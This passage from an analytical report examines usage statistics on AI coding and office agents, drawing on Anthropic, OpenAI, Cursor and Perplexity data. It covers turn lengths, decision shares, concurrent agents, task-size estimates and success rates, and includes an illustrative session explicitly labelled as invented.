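| New prompt text, output and reasoning | Between 62 and 100 | About 90 |
| Output and reasoning only | About 12 | About 7 |

Excluding cached text, agents and humans used roughly the same number of tokens. Humans probably still accounted for more output tokens, although the 1% figure for agents is rounded and a small error in it would affect the comparison. Among OpenAI's business customers, by contrast, Codex already writes most of the output tokens. The data therefore support the claim that agents use seven times as many tokens as humans, but not that they do seven times as much work.

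Paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold, EconoTimes reported in *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token therefore fell by 83%. More caching, price cuts or a move to cheaper models would each produce such a fall. Spending is an imperfect guide to the amount of delegated work, but it gives less weight than token counts do to text that costs almost nothing to repeat.

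The traffic is good evidence that developers now run far more multi-step loops than they did in early 2025. The rise in tool calls, together with the huge volume of repeated text, is hard to explain without a large increase in agent use. Longer prompts and greater use of reasoning models are weaker evidence, because each could have a more ordinary explanation.

It is less clear how far this applies outside OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that its users are disproportionately developers, and that their data miss enterprise use elsewhere, locally run models and companies' internal systems. Claude Code use through an Anthropic subscription normally does not appear in the data either. Some of the growth may also come from developers who already ran agents through another service and switched to OpenRouter.

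The publishers also have a stake in the findings. a16z invests in AI companies and OpenRouter sells access to models, so both benefit if people believe that agents are taking over. In August 2026, Martin Casado of a16z welcomed the payments company Stripe's agreement to buy OpenRouter as a good thing for everybody (*OpenRouter & Stripe*, 2026). There is no sign that the counts are wrong, but the interpretation goes further than the data in places. For example, Aubakirova and colleagues write in a summary on a16z's site that sessions have more turns, although the study does not report turns per session.

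Token counts also don't show how closely anyone supervised the work. A 20-step agent run adds the same 290,000 input tokens to the total whether a programmer approves each step or starts the run and goes to bed.

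## What happens in a terminal coding agent session

The logs of a coding agent show what a person asked for and how long the agent worked before handing back control, which token totals don't. Anthropic's two studies of Claude Code use such logs. The autonomy study, from February 2026, times individual turns, and the expertise study, from June 2026, looks at whole sessions. In a typical turn, a person types an instruction and Claude works for less than a minute, though a few turns last far longer. A typical session ends after about four turns.

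### One session, turn by turn

The following session is invented, but its proportions are close to Anthropic's figures. A developer maintains a public library's room-booking website. Since the clocks changed, some bookings have appeared an hour early, so she opens Claude Code in a terminal.

She first asks for the cause and tells Claude not to change anything yet. Claude searches for code that handles dates, reads five files, looks through recent changes and runs a short test. After eight actions and 50 seconds, it reports that the site stores local times without recording the time zone. It suggests either correcting the display or storing every time in UTC, a standard time that doesn't change in summer.

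The developer chooses UTC and adds that existing bookings need converting too. Claude reads seven more files, edits five, writes a conversion script and two new tests, and runs all the tests. One fails, so Claude opens it, corrects a line and runs the tests again. This turn takes 19 actions and four minutes.

Next she has Claude test the script on a copy of the database and show her ten bookings before and after it runs, which takes seven actions and 40 seconds. Finally she asks Claude to save the changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, so that the live site doesn't change. That takes four actions and 15 seconds.

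The library session has 38 actions, or 9.5 per prompt. In Anthropic's June data, a prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The median turn in the library session lasted 45 seconds, but one turn took up more than two-thirds of Claude's working time.

The order of the actions is realistic too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Agents usually began a turn by reading and searching, then edited files and built the software, and often finished with git, which tracks versions of code. Shell commands, which run programs and manage files, made up more than 45% of the 2 million tool calls, while file edits made up 14%. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that works for the first.

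### Who makes which decisions

For the June study, Anthropic had a model list every meaningful decision in a session, classify each as planning or execution, and attribute it to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

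The library session might produce a list like this:

| Decision | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause before changing anything | Planning | Developer |
| Store times in UTC | Planning | Developer |
| Convert existing bookings | Planning | Developer |
| Try the script on a copy first | Planning | Developer |
| Judge the result by comparing ten bookings | Planning | Developer |
| Add tests for the clock changes | Planning | Claude |
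| Leave the reminder emails as they are | Planning | Claude |
| Save the work on a separate branch | Execution | Developer |
| Which files to edit | Execution | Claude |
| How the conversion script works | Execution | Claude |
| Which date functions to use | Execution | Claude |
| How to repair the failing test | Execution | Claude |

The developer made five of the seven planning decisions (71%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%).

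Much of this list also depends on the classifier's judgement. The developer chose UTC, but from two options that Claude had picked. The list combines the dozens of small choices involved in writing the script into one, and listing them separately would have lowered the developer's share of execution. Claude may never have mentioned the reminder emails, in which case neither the developer nor the classifier would know there had been a decision to make.

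Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but acknowledges that some sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. The 70% and 20% figures are therefore better treated as rough estimates of the division of labour.

No outside study has repeated the measurement, but Baumann and colleagues come closest. They had a model sort users by how they behaved over a session, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and precisely corrects how the agent pursues it. This suggests that people care about execution more than a 20% share might imply. Both findings can be true, since someone can correct three details and leave 30 others to the agent.

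The number of actions Claude takes per turn depends partly on who makes the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### Why the median turn and the longest turns tell different stories

In the February study, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

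Both can be true because the median is the length of the middle turn, while the 99.9th percentile depends on the few longest. Out of 10,000 turns, only ten are longer than the 99.9th percentile. If ten more turns run past 45 minutes, that percentile rises to at least 45 minutes, and the median hardly moves. The near-doubling therefore shows that some people were leaving Claude to work for much longer, but it doesn't show that most users had changed anything.

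The 99.9th percentile can also fall without anyone changing their habits. If newcomers add another 10,000 turns, all of them short, the 99.9th percentile drops to the length that only the 20 longest turns exceed. Something like this may explain why the figure fell somewhat after mid-January, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model.

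Ordinary tasks may also have changed in size even though the median turn length stayed stable. Faster models and subagents working in parallel shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them, and the two effects could cancel out.

Rare long turns take up much of the agent's time. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,265 sessions of day-to-day Claude Code and Codex use by 43 people, including themselves. The median request took 38 seconds and the mean was 4.3 minutes, so the shorter half of the requests accounted for at most 7% of the total time.

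Output is just as uneven. Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, or about 3,200 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, close to the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude, that takes over a minute. Claude would not normally have time to write that much in a turn of median length, so a minority of long turns must be raising the average.

### Turn lengths in other data

Two companies have published comparable figures. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering teams. Zed's *Agent Metrics* covers users of its code editor who agreed to share data. They can run Zed's own agent or other companies' agents in the editor.

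| Source | Turns covered | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code use, late 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | No figure in the main text | No figure in the main text | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code in open-source projects, January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | Under 1.5 minutes | No figure in the text | 55 minutes |
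| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes | No figure |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code at client companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | No figure in the text | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Zed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zed's own agent, March 2026 | 47 to 55 seconds | 5 to 7 minutes | No figure | No figure |

The sources agree that most turns end within about a minute. Jellyfish's formula adds a minute to every turn, so its median cannot be less than one minute and is less informative than it looks.

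The datasets agree less about longer turns. The 90th percentile is under 90 seconds in SWE-chat but above five minutes in two other datasets. SWE-chat also reports a mean of 6.3 minutes for turns that involve writing code and 3.5 minutes for those that involve understanding or testing it. Those means are hard to reconcile with its 90th percentile, so they may include agents other than Claude Code, or a few turns that ran for days.

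None of the later data shows the 99.9th percentile continuing to double every few months. In SWE-chat, it fluctuated between January and September 2026, while the median stayed fairly stable. Jellyfish Research found that the 99.9th percentile stayed between 70 and 100 minutes for Opus 4.6. For the newer Opus 4.7, it briefly passed 150 minutes, then settled near 90.

Turn length also depends on how fast the model runs. In March 2026, the 90th-percentile turn length for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zed's agent rose 44% in three weeks. Zed could not tell whether the cause was overloaded servers, a change in how the model handled long sessions or something else. A longer turn could therefore mean only a longer wait for the same result.

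### Waiting inside a turn

An agent can spend much of its running time waiting for tools rather than thinking or writing. In Zhu and colleagues' data, tools took up about 60% of the time between a request and the final answer. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. Some of that may be time spent waiting for a person, because a tool call's logged duration can include the wait for an approval or the answer to a question.

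Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of the longest turns. In one, an agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks on its code to finish. In another, the agent ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. Work on login and permission systems involved the least waiting.

Jellyfish concludes that long turns are more productive. The longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as turns below the 90th percentile. But they also lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute.

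Anthropic's measure can also include turns in which the person was present. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a developer may click "yes" a dozen times within one turn.

### How many prompts and actions a session contains

Several other datasets can be compared with Anthropic's figures of four turns per session and ten actions per prompt. The largest covers 13.5 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from one week in June 2026, analysed by researchers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The Copilot figures below come from *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), Daniel Vaughan's summary of the researchers' paper. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted the messages in 20,574 public sessions, some from an early release of SWE-chat.

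| Source | Prompts per session | Tool calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 4 in a typical session | About 10 on average |
| Baumann and colleagues | Mean about 13 | Mean about 9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Median 1, mean 9 | Median 2, mean 11 |
| GitHub Copilot, from Daniel Vaughan | Median 3, mean 6 | Mean about 7 |
| Tang and colleagues | Median 5 for Claude Code, 3 for Cursor, 1 for Codex | No figure |
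| Zed | Mean 11 for Claude's agent, 5.5 for Zed's own | No figure |

The average numbers of tool calls are close, even though the users and products are very different. But the median in Zhu and colleagues' data is two, which suggests that "ten actions per prompt" does not describe the typical prompt. Many prompts, such as a question about a file the agent has already opened, need at most a couple of tool calls, while a few lead to a hundred or more.

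The number of prompts varies more, partly because people differ in when they close a session. One developer may keep the same session open for a week, and another may start a new one for every request. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data stayed open for about five minutes, but 1% stayed open for more than eight days.

A session with one prompt isn't necessarily a successful handover. Cursor, which sells a code editor and agents, reported that in June 2026 only about a third of single-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes for others to review. More than four in five conversations with 12 or more turns led to one. Short conversations probably include quick questions and abandoned attempts as well as tasks that went right the first time.

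Within each turn, the agent triggers most of the calls to the model. It triggered 87% of calls in the Copilot data, and Zhu and colleagues' figures imply about 89%. *CacheWise* (2026), which used Claude Code logs from volunteers in one lab, found that tools triggered 20 times as many calls as users did, at the median. These figures don't measure how much the agent decides, because reading a file and designing a database can each take one call.

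### From fixing code to running software

In the June study, a model classified each session by its main purpose into one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had recorded code changes.

| Kind of work | Whole period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
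| Fixing broken code | 26% | 33% | 19% |
| Writing new code | 25% | No figure in the main text | No figure in the main text |
| Operating software | 17% | 14% | 21% |
| Planning changes or exploring existing systems | 14% | No figure in the main text | No figure in the main text |
| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% | About 10% | About 20% |
| Testing code or orchestrating other agents | 5% | No figure in the main text | No figure in the main text |

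Operating software includes installing it, changing its settings and monitoring it while it runs. A developer who has Claude put a new version of a website online is doing this kind of work, even if Claude writes no code.

The total number of fixing sessions may well have grown even though their share fell, since the number of Claude Code users doubled in early 2026 alone. If the number of sessions doubled over the period, 33 fixing sessions out of every 100 would become 38 out of every 200.

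The share may have fallen because better models introduce fewer errors, or find and fix them before handing the work back. In the library session, Claude fixed a failing test partway through a turn, so the user didn't need a separate debugging session. New users may also have brought different work. Debugging also fell in chat data from 2025, though by less, which makes the change less likely to be specific to Claude Code.

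Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, based on real job postings. The average estimated value rose by 27% between October and April. It rose by 43% for building tasks, 34% for operating tasks and 32% for fixing tasks, so a change in the mix of work doesn't explain the whole increase. Anthropic calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks rather than to price them.

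Cursor reports a similar change among its customers. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about documentation rose by 62%, software architecture by 52% and code review by 51%, but messages about visual design rose by only 15%. Highly complex messages rose by 68% and simple ones by 22%, with a delay of four to six weeks after better models arrived. Cursor interprets the results as evidence that better models create more work for its product, and it benefits if customers believe this.

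If all messages grew by 44% and documentation by 62%, documentation's share rose by only about an eighth. In Claude Code, the combined share of writing and data analysis doubled.

The share of prompts that ask for code also depends on which prompts are counted. In an earlier study by Sarkar, nearly two-thirds of first messages to Cursor's agent asked it to implement code, according to LeadDev. But Baumann and colleagues classified every prompt in each session and found that only 12% asked for new code. Another 18% asked for explanations of existing code, 13% were about git, 12% were about debugging, and nearly a third fitted none of their categories. People may open with a request for code and then spend the rest of the session asking about it, testing it and saving it.

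### Sessions without a person, and the time between turns

The June study leaves out non-interactive use, which is its largest gap. For example, a company might have its systems start a session for every error report that arrives overnight, so that a proposed fix is ready in the morning.

Including such sessions would probably lower both the average number of turns per session and the share of planning decisions that people make during a session. The overnight session has one prompt, perhaps dozens of actions and no interruptions. Whoever wrote the program made the main planning decisions, possibly months earlier, and left Claude to make the rest. The published figures exclude these sessions, so they describe delegation by people who are still taking part.

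Outside data doesn't fill this gap. Baumann and colleagues filter out sessions that appear to come from bots. Jellyfish Research's records do not directly distinguish interactive from automated use, which may be one reason its longest turns are so much longer than Anthropic's.

SWE-chat has limitations too. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the session may never reach the dataset, so failed attempts are probably underrepresented. The sessions come from public projects, and developers inside large companies may work differently.

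Logs also leave out most of what people do between turns. In Zhu and colleagues' data, waiting for the person made up 92% of the time sessions were open, and still 64% after they capped each gap at one hour. The log shows the same gap whether a developer spends 20 minutes checking Claude's changes line by line or eating lunch.

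## Longer and parallel tasks in OpenAI's Codex

Users can start another agent while one is still working. The log of a single session doesn't show this, but OpenAI can combine all of a person's Codex sessions. Johnston and colleagues did so for early June 2026 and found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Some requests had also become much larger. In May, about a quarter of the personal users in their sample requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Both figures describe the most a user did in a week or a month, so they don't indicate the size of a typical request or whether the agents finished the work.

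### Three groups of users

Johnston and colleagues compare personal accounts, which range from the Free plan to Pro, with organisational accounts on Business and Enterprise plans and with OpenAI's own staff. As in Anthropic's Index, models labelled samples of requests and the researchers worked only with the totals:

- **Kind of task.** A model sorted requests from 4% of outside users into categories such as bug fixing, spreadsheets and message drafting.
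- **Kind of user.** A model labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use, and each user received the label that came up most often over 30 days. In a small check on OpenAI employees, this rule classed more than 90% of engineers as developers.
- **Size of task.** A model estimated how long each request would take a person. This sample covers only 0.1% of personal accounts, all of which had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data.

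The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported a total of over 5 million in early June. Wider access probably explains part of the growth, because OpenAI opened Codex to its Free and Go plans when it launched the macOS app in February.

| Measure, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
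|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Fewer than 1% | 17.3% | Nearly 98% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The staff figure in the first row comes from The Next Web, which puts the share at roughly 40% in August 2025.

The first two rows cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex, but the last two cover only Codex users. This makes a large difference for personal accounts. If a quarter of Codex's personal users asked for an eight-hour task, they made up fewer than three in every thousand personal users of ChatGPT or Codex.

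Johnston and colleagues describe Codex use as production rather than consultation because people mostly ask it to carry out work. Debugging and document editing fit this description well, but questions about existing code, which are closer to consultation, were also among the most common detailed categories.

### Several agents at once

Codex keeps each piece of work in its own thread, and a user can have agents working in several threads at once. Johnston and colleagues counted two agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and recorded each user's highest count in the week before 11 June. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once, and most of the others never had more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users had five or more running at once.

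A single minute can set a user's weekly peak. Someone who has one agent rewriting a report and meanwhile asks two others a quick question each reaches a peak of three, even if they never run three at once again. The 10% figure therefore includes both people who run several agents at once all day and people who did so only briefly, perhaps by accident.

Axios reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from trying to follow the fast-moving work of several agents at once.

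Some Codex users also save instructions as "skills" so that they don't have to explain the same job every time. A skill is a folder with written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts or reference files. A team could use one to keep its weekly sales report in the same format. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June.

The 26.6% figure includes users of skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, and of skills bundled into plugins for services like Google Drive, so it overstates how many people had designed a workflow themselves. Johnston and colleagues found that plugins and custom skills drove most of the growth, so more people were setting up repeatable work.

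### How one day can contain 71 agent hours

Johnston and colleagues count all overlapping turns towards a person's daily total and assign each turn's full length to the day it began. Suppose an employee starts two agents at 9 am, and each works until 5 pm. At 4 pm the employee starts a third, which works until 2 am. The first two agents add 16 hours and the third adds ten, so the total for the first day is 26 agent hours, although the employee was at work for only eight.

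At OpenAI, users at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 agent hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock or nine running through an eight-hour workday. The median employee's total on 11 June was 2.5 hours. Both figures count only people who used Codex on the day measured.

OpenAI later published totals for its research organisation, which includes managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compares agents' running time with human labour. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its main results.

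| Date | Group | What the figure measures | Agent hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Staff using Codex that day | Median | 2.5 |
| Early June | Staff using Codex that day | 99th percentile | About 71 |
| Mid-August | Research organisation | Total agent time per eight hours of human labour | About 25 |
| October | Research organisation | Average per researcher | About 46 |

The table shows much heavier use in the autumn, but the typical employee did not necessarily go from 2.5 hours to 46. Researchers use agents more than other staff do, and the October figure is an average rather than a median.

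eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that three times the agent hours produce three times the scientific output. In August, experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably.

### How a model estimates human time

To measure the size of tasks, Johnston and colleagues gave Codex conversations to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked how many minutes an experienced person would need to complete the user's request without AI. They told the model to count only hands-on work and ignore waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time. For example, the estimate for moving a shop's website to a different programming language might be 40 hours.

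The researchers tested the method on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each problem. The model's estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The model usually estimated longer times than those solvers took, which is reasonable because the fastest competitive programmers are much quicker than an ordinary professional.

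So the model can roughly distinguish easy problems from hard ones. The test is of little use for assessing the eight-hour threshold, because Codeforces contests usually last two or three hours. Contest problems also come with complete descriptions, but a request to fix a company's billing system might take an hour or a week, depending on code that the model may have only partial access to.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a companion post to the paper, calls the estimates "directional rather than exact". A consistent error would matter less for the trend, since it would affect December and May alike. But the model that made the estimates could see transcripts of the agent's work, so if newer agents wrote longer and more detailed transcripts, its estimates could have risen even for the same kind of request.

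### Why one long request doesn't make most requests long

The share of sampled users who sent at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For work that would take more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, about twelvefold. The paper's abstract describes this rise as "nearly tenfold", apparently because it counts from the start of 2026 instead of December.

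Sending more requests makes it more likely that at least one of them will be long. Suppose every request has the same chance, p, of being an eight-hour task. The chance that a user who sends n requests in a month will send at least one such task is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of requests are for tasks of eight hours or longer, someone who sends two requests has a 2% chance of sending at least one that long, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. These results are very close to the real figures for December and May, even though the share of long requests in this example stays at 1% and only the number of requests per person changes.

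Real requests probably got longer. If they had stayed the same size, the average user would have had to send at least 12 times as many in May as in December to produce the reported rise. That seems unlikely when so many new users were joining, though some of them may have brought larger projects.

Large requests also tend to come at the start of a thread. The first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. Someone might ask for an entire booking system, then for a larger button or a different date format, so a thread with an eight-hour task can still consist mostly of small requests.

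### Whether the agents finish the work

The estimated time measures what a person asked for. In the shop website example, the estimate would be 40 hours whether Codex moved the whole site successfully, stopped halfway or broke the checkout page. The rise in eight-hour requests is therefore evidence that people are more willing to try delegating large tasks, but it doesn't measure how often Codex completes them successfully.

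OpenAI's reports on its researchers come closer to answering that. For the September report, the company used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several ranges of task length. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

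The September results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 70 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 35 of those succeed, the reported success rate is 50%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere between 35% and 65%. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier for agents, because an agent can check its own work when there is a test to pass.

The November report gives success rates for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI, these rose as follows:

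| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Despite these large improvements in seven months, agents in October still failed or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly two-thirds of the longer ones.

The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing tasks that suit agents better. Success in the November report depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

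A change in the mix of tasks could raise the success rate even if agents did not improve. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and agents got no better at either. If checks on training runs rose from 10% to 39% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46%. The September report did find that the use of agents to monitor runs increased notably between January and August. Models also improved during the year, so the change in mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

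Estimates of how long a task AI models can reliably complete differ widely. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The benchmark-based estimate for September was that the best models could complete tasks that take humans 26.7 hours, with 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

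Unlike in a benchmark, when a real task fails, the agent isn't always at fault. A researcher may ask for something impossible, leave out a necessary detail or lose interest halfway through. But people who delegate work have to deal with those failures too, so the 12-minute figure is probably a better guide than a benchmark to how often someone at OpenAI can hand over a research task without supervising it.

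Agents can also finish a task without doing it well. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. The September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens that agents wrote, so people still seem to decide most of what is worth doing.

### How far OpenAI's own use predicts other companies'

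Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's staff as a preview of how people may use agents once most obstacles to adoption are gone. Some evidence supports this. Engineers at OpenAI adopted Codex first and other departments followed, and outside organisations seem to be starting in the same order. The researchers found that outside organisations in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI had in the second half of 2025.

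However, the heaviest users at OpenAI were pulling further ahead. In spring 2026, daily running time at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% among OpenAI staff, about 50% among personal users and about 25% among organisational users. There is no sign in these figures that other companies had begun to catch up, though they might still do so if they were following OpenAI with a delay of several months.

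Cost is one likely reason. OpenAI puts no limit on how much its staff use its models. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen. Over 20 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $48,000 a month. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, but most other companies would want to see a large benefit before spending anything like that, even with a discount.

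OpenAI's staff also know the models unusually well, and much of their work is on code or data that an agent can open and test. A hospital or law firm may have to deny an agent access to the files it would need. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that permissions and security requirements affect adoption, and that OpenAI is not a typical organisation today.

OpenAI also pushed its staff to switch to Codex, running training sessions and collecting feedback on how to use it in more of the company's work. During this push, Codex's share of output tokens in legal, recruiting and similar departments rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in the spring. This suggests that a determined employer can very quickly change which tool people use, including people who don't write code.

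It is less clear how much this changed the way those people worked. A lawyer who used to ask ChatGPT about contract terms might now ask Codex the same questions. That would move all of their tokens to an agentic product, even though they delegate nothing new. So OpenAI's 99.8% figure shows that Codex has replaced ChatGPT at the company, but not how much more its staff delegate.

Anthropic reports a similarly high ratio of agent hours to employee hours, but it is also an AI company with expert staff and its own models. A better test would be to give employees at an ordinary company the same unlimited access and training. If they still used agents for only an hour or two a day, OpenAI's heavy use would have more to do with the kind of work it does than with the price of the tools.

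## Delegation outside software development

Most American workplaces use AI far less than OpenAI does. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These surveys count any use, including asking a chatbot a question, so at most 16% of employees could be delegating whole tasks to AI every day.

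Among people who delegate, software development's share of use depends heavily on the product and the unit of measurement. It accounts for about half of agent activity on Anthropic's API but less than a tenth of Cowork sessions.

### Half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API

For its autonomy study, Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls from its API by field. Nearly 50% were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. By comparison, computer and mathematical occupations make up 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

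The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* has an overstated title, because half of the calls were for work other than software development. Coding's share of the tasks may also differ from its share of the calls. If a coding task took 40 calls on average and any other task took eight, coding could account for half of the calls but only one in six tasks.

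The calls outside coding included sending meeting reminders, sorting customer service requests and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic could not always tell whether an agent was doing real work or taking part in a test.

### Office work in Cowork

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May. A model sorted them into 20 categories, including these:

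| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets | 33.4% |
| Content and copywriting, such as slide decks and proposals | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% |
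| Customer support | 0.8% |

Anthropic calls the two largest categories "the work around the work" because many jobs involve these tasks, but few people would call them their main responsibility. A lawyer, for example, might have Cowork format and file documents but still make the legal judgements themselves.

Programmers mostly use Claude Code for programming, so software's small share of Cowork sessions doesn't mean that they delegate little. The business processes category includes much of the work in finance, marketing and human resources, because the scheme has no separate categories for them. Lawyers are a small part of the workforce, so they could be using Cowork as much as anyone else even at 1.3% of sessions.

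Anthropic sampled up to a fixed number of sessions per hour, so the data give each category's share of use but not the total amount. Without totals, readers can't combine the Cowork and API figures into an overall share for software.

### Browser agents and personal errands

A browser agent clicks, types and fills in forms on websites. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, from its launch in July 2025 to late October. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity. The researchers counted a request as agentic only if the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, such as email, so web searches alone did not count.

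In a sample of 100,000 agent users, 55% of agentic requests were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. Productivity was the largest topic at 36%, followed by learning at 21%, media at 16% and shopping at 10%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. One example in the paper is a request to unsubscribe from all promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month. This is delegation, but it would be unlikely to appear in a study of coding agents.

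The study excluded business accounts, so it probably understates work use. It also left out the rare requests that triggered several separate actions in outside software, and those requests may have been some of the most ambitious.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try two early browser agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks typical of those advertised for agents. The participants were generally impressed, but they often misjudged what the agents could do.

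Perplexity has since released Computer, an agent for longer jobs. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski et al., 2026) compares sessions in which people sent almost identical first requests to Computer and to Search, Perplexity's ordinary search product. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Follow-up messages to Computer more often involved checking or extending the result than those to Search. The researchers estimate that the matched tasks took 36 minutes with Computer and would have taken a person using Search 269 minutes.

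The matching pairs similar opening requests, but the people who made them may have wanted different things. Someone who asks Search about the market for electric bicycles may want a paragraph, while someone who asks Computer may want a full report. If so, part of the estimated saving comes from work that the Search user never intended to do.

### Agents that companies build for themselves

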